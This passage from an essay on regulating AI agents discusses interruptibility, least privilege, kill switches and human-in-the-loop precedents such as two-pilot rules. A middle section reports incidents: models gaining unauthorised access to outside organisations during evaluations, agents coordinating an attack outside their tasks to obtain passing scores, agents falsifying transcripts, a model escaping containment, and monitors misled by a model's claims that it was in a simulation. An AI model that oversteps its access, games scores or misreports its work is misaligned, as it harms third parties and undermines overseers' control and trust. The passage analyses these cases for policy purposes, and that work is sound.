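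**Interruptibility** means people can stop an agent while it is working. The stop has to work without the agent's cooperation, and it should leave the firm's accounts in a usable state.

**Human oversight** lets people review what an agent does and change or reverse it. Like interruptibility, it applies while the agent is operating.

An inspector could check the first two fairly directly, by listing an agent's passwords and spending limits, then ordering a halt and timing it. Oversight is harder to check from a record of approvals. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish how well they can oversee and intervene in what agents do on the companies' own systems. If companies all measured this the same way, a regulator could set a minimum.

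Responsibility is also divided among several parties. One company may train the model, another may host it, volunteers may write the scaffold, and the customer may give the agent a bank password. Bengio and colleagues conclude that none of them alone can make an agent reliable and secure. A rule would therefore have to specify who is responsible when an agent is given too much access.

Least privilege also becomes less practical as an agent becomes more general. An engineer can list the permissions a payment agent needs, but an assistant that may have to book a flight, edit a contract and repair a website needs either broad access from the start or a new grant for each job. Granting access job by job brings back the approval prompts that most users accept without much thought.

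### Agents that got past their limits in tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests that were supposed to keep them away from outsiders. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. In all four, the model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and left the connection open.

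The models responded differently to signs that they had reached the real internet. An internal research model stopped its attack when it realised its target was real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the test from points partway through. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 continued despite considerable evidence that its surroundings were real, and in reruns it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

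METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the July break-in at Hugging Face. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack, despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible and were looking for another way to get a passing score.

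These 1,200 agents also show how hard it would be to apply a limit on running computation. Aguirre counts all the computation that could have changed an output, back to the last significant human contribution. By that method, agents that rely on one another's messages are in effect a single system, although nobody at OpenAI had decided to build it. Regulators who looked for such links in the agents' own records might be misled, since METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale.

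In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions in that test too. The testers had granted more access than they wanted the model to use, and no technical barrier failed.

These incidents are poor evidence about everyday use because the tests were meant to measure hacking skill, and Anthropic had turned off the safeguards that come with its products. In its four cases, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence. It also believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four, which is a point in favour of permission limits.

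But they show how a cap that relies on a boundary, rather than on the model's lack of ability, can become riskier as models improve. Each of Anthropic's runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. A model that lost track of long tasks, as GPT-4 did, would probably have achieved much less through the same open connection. If greater ability makes the average lapse ten times as harmful, the boundary has to fail a tenth as often to keep the expected harm the same. Security therefore has to keep improving as generality scales.

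Monitoring can back up a boundary, but it has some gaps. Anthropic found that its newer live monitors reliably blocked this kind of behaviour. Other software, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's statements that everything was simulated.

OpenAI has since strengthened its own boundaries. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a research model escaped a restricted training environment on 20 September and that a kill switch failed. In November, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) in the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, OpenAI said that it trains models without an internet connection and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects a model has reached the internet. It also said that staff can stop a research model's output within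 35 seconds of giving the order. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate measures for models that its staff or customers use.

A regulator could test the 35-second figure in a drill, which makes it more useful than a general promise of human control. But an agent that sends ten requests a second could send 350 in that time, and stopping its output would not undo them. Complete isolation is easier to require during training than afterwards, because a payment agent, for example, needs a connection to a bank to pay anyone.

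### Human roles that rules have protected

Some rules have kept people in charge of partly automated work for decades. US airlines must have at least two pilots on every flight, although modern airliners can land automatically. In Europe, manufacturers have explored leaving one pilot at the controls during cruise while the other rests. A study for the EU's aviation regulator concluded in 2025 that there wasn't enough evidence that this is as safe as keeping both pilots at the controls.

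Rules did not protect the job of the flight engineer, who monitored the engines, fuel and electrical systems on many older airliners. As new aircraft automated much of that work, pilots' unions fought to keep a third crew member. In 1981, a US presidential task force concluded that two people could fly the new aircraft safely, and the job gradually disappeared. The two-pilot rule has lasted partly because nobody has yet made an equally convincing case for a single pilot.

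Nuclear powers have made similar commitments about launch decisions. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France said they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, the US and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Outsiders can't verify these promises, and a person who makes the final decision may still rely on a machine for their understanding of events. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because the system reported so few missiles. If software had already combined and interpreted the evidence, an officer in his position might have had fewer details to question.

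Both roles have features that help a rule last. An inspector can count the pilots in a cockpit, and launching a nuclear weapon is a rare and unmistakable act. Few organisations can fly airliners or launch nuclear weapons, and governments license or run all of them. The two-pilot rule also binds competing airlines equally, so none loses business by obeying it. The savings from removing the person are small compared with the cost of an accident, and pilots' unions defend the rule.

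General-purpose AI shares only some of these features. A handful of companies build the leading closed models, so a regulator could inspect those companies and hold them to the same standard. But their customers make many decisions, most of them minor, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a person really made a given one. The savings from removing people also grow as AI improves. And once a model can be downloaded, licensing its developer no longer controls who uses it.

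Individual actions can be more like a missile launch or an airline flight. A bank could refuse any payment above $10,000 until a person confirmed it, no matter which AI system sent the order or how the system's owner had modified it. Bengio and colleagues recommend research on a similar check against biological weapons, in which suppliers screen commercial orders for DNA. Such rules would work even against downloadable models, because the bank or supplier enforces them. The bank would still need to distinguish its customer from an agent using the customer's password, and the rules would not stop harmful actions that require no bank, supplier or other gatekeeper.
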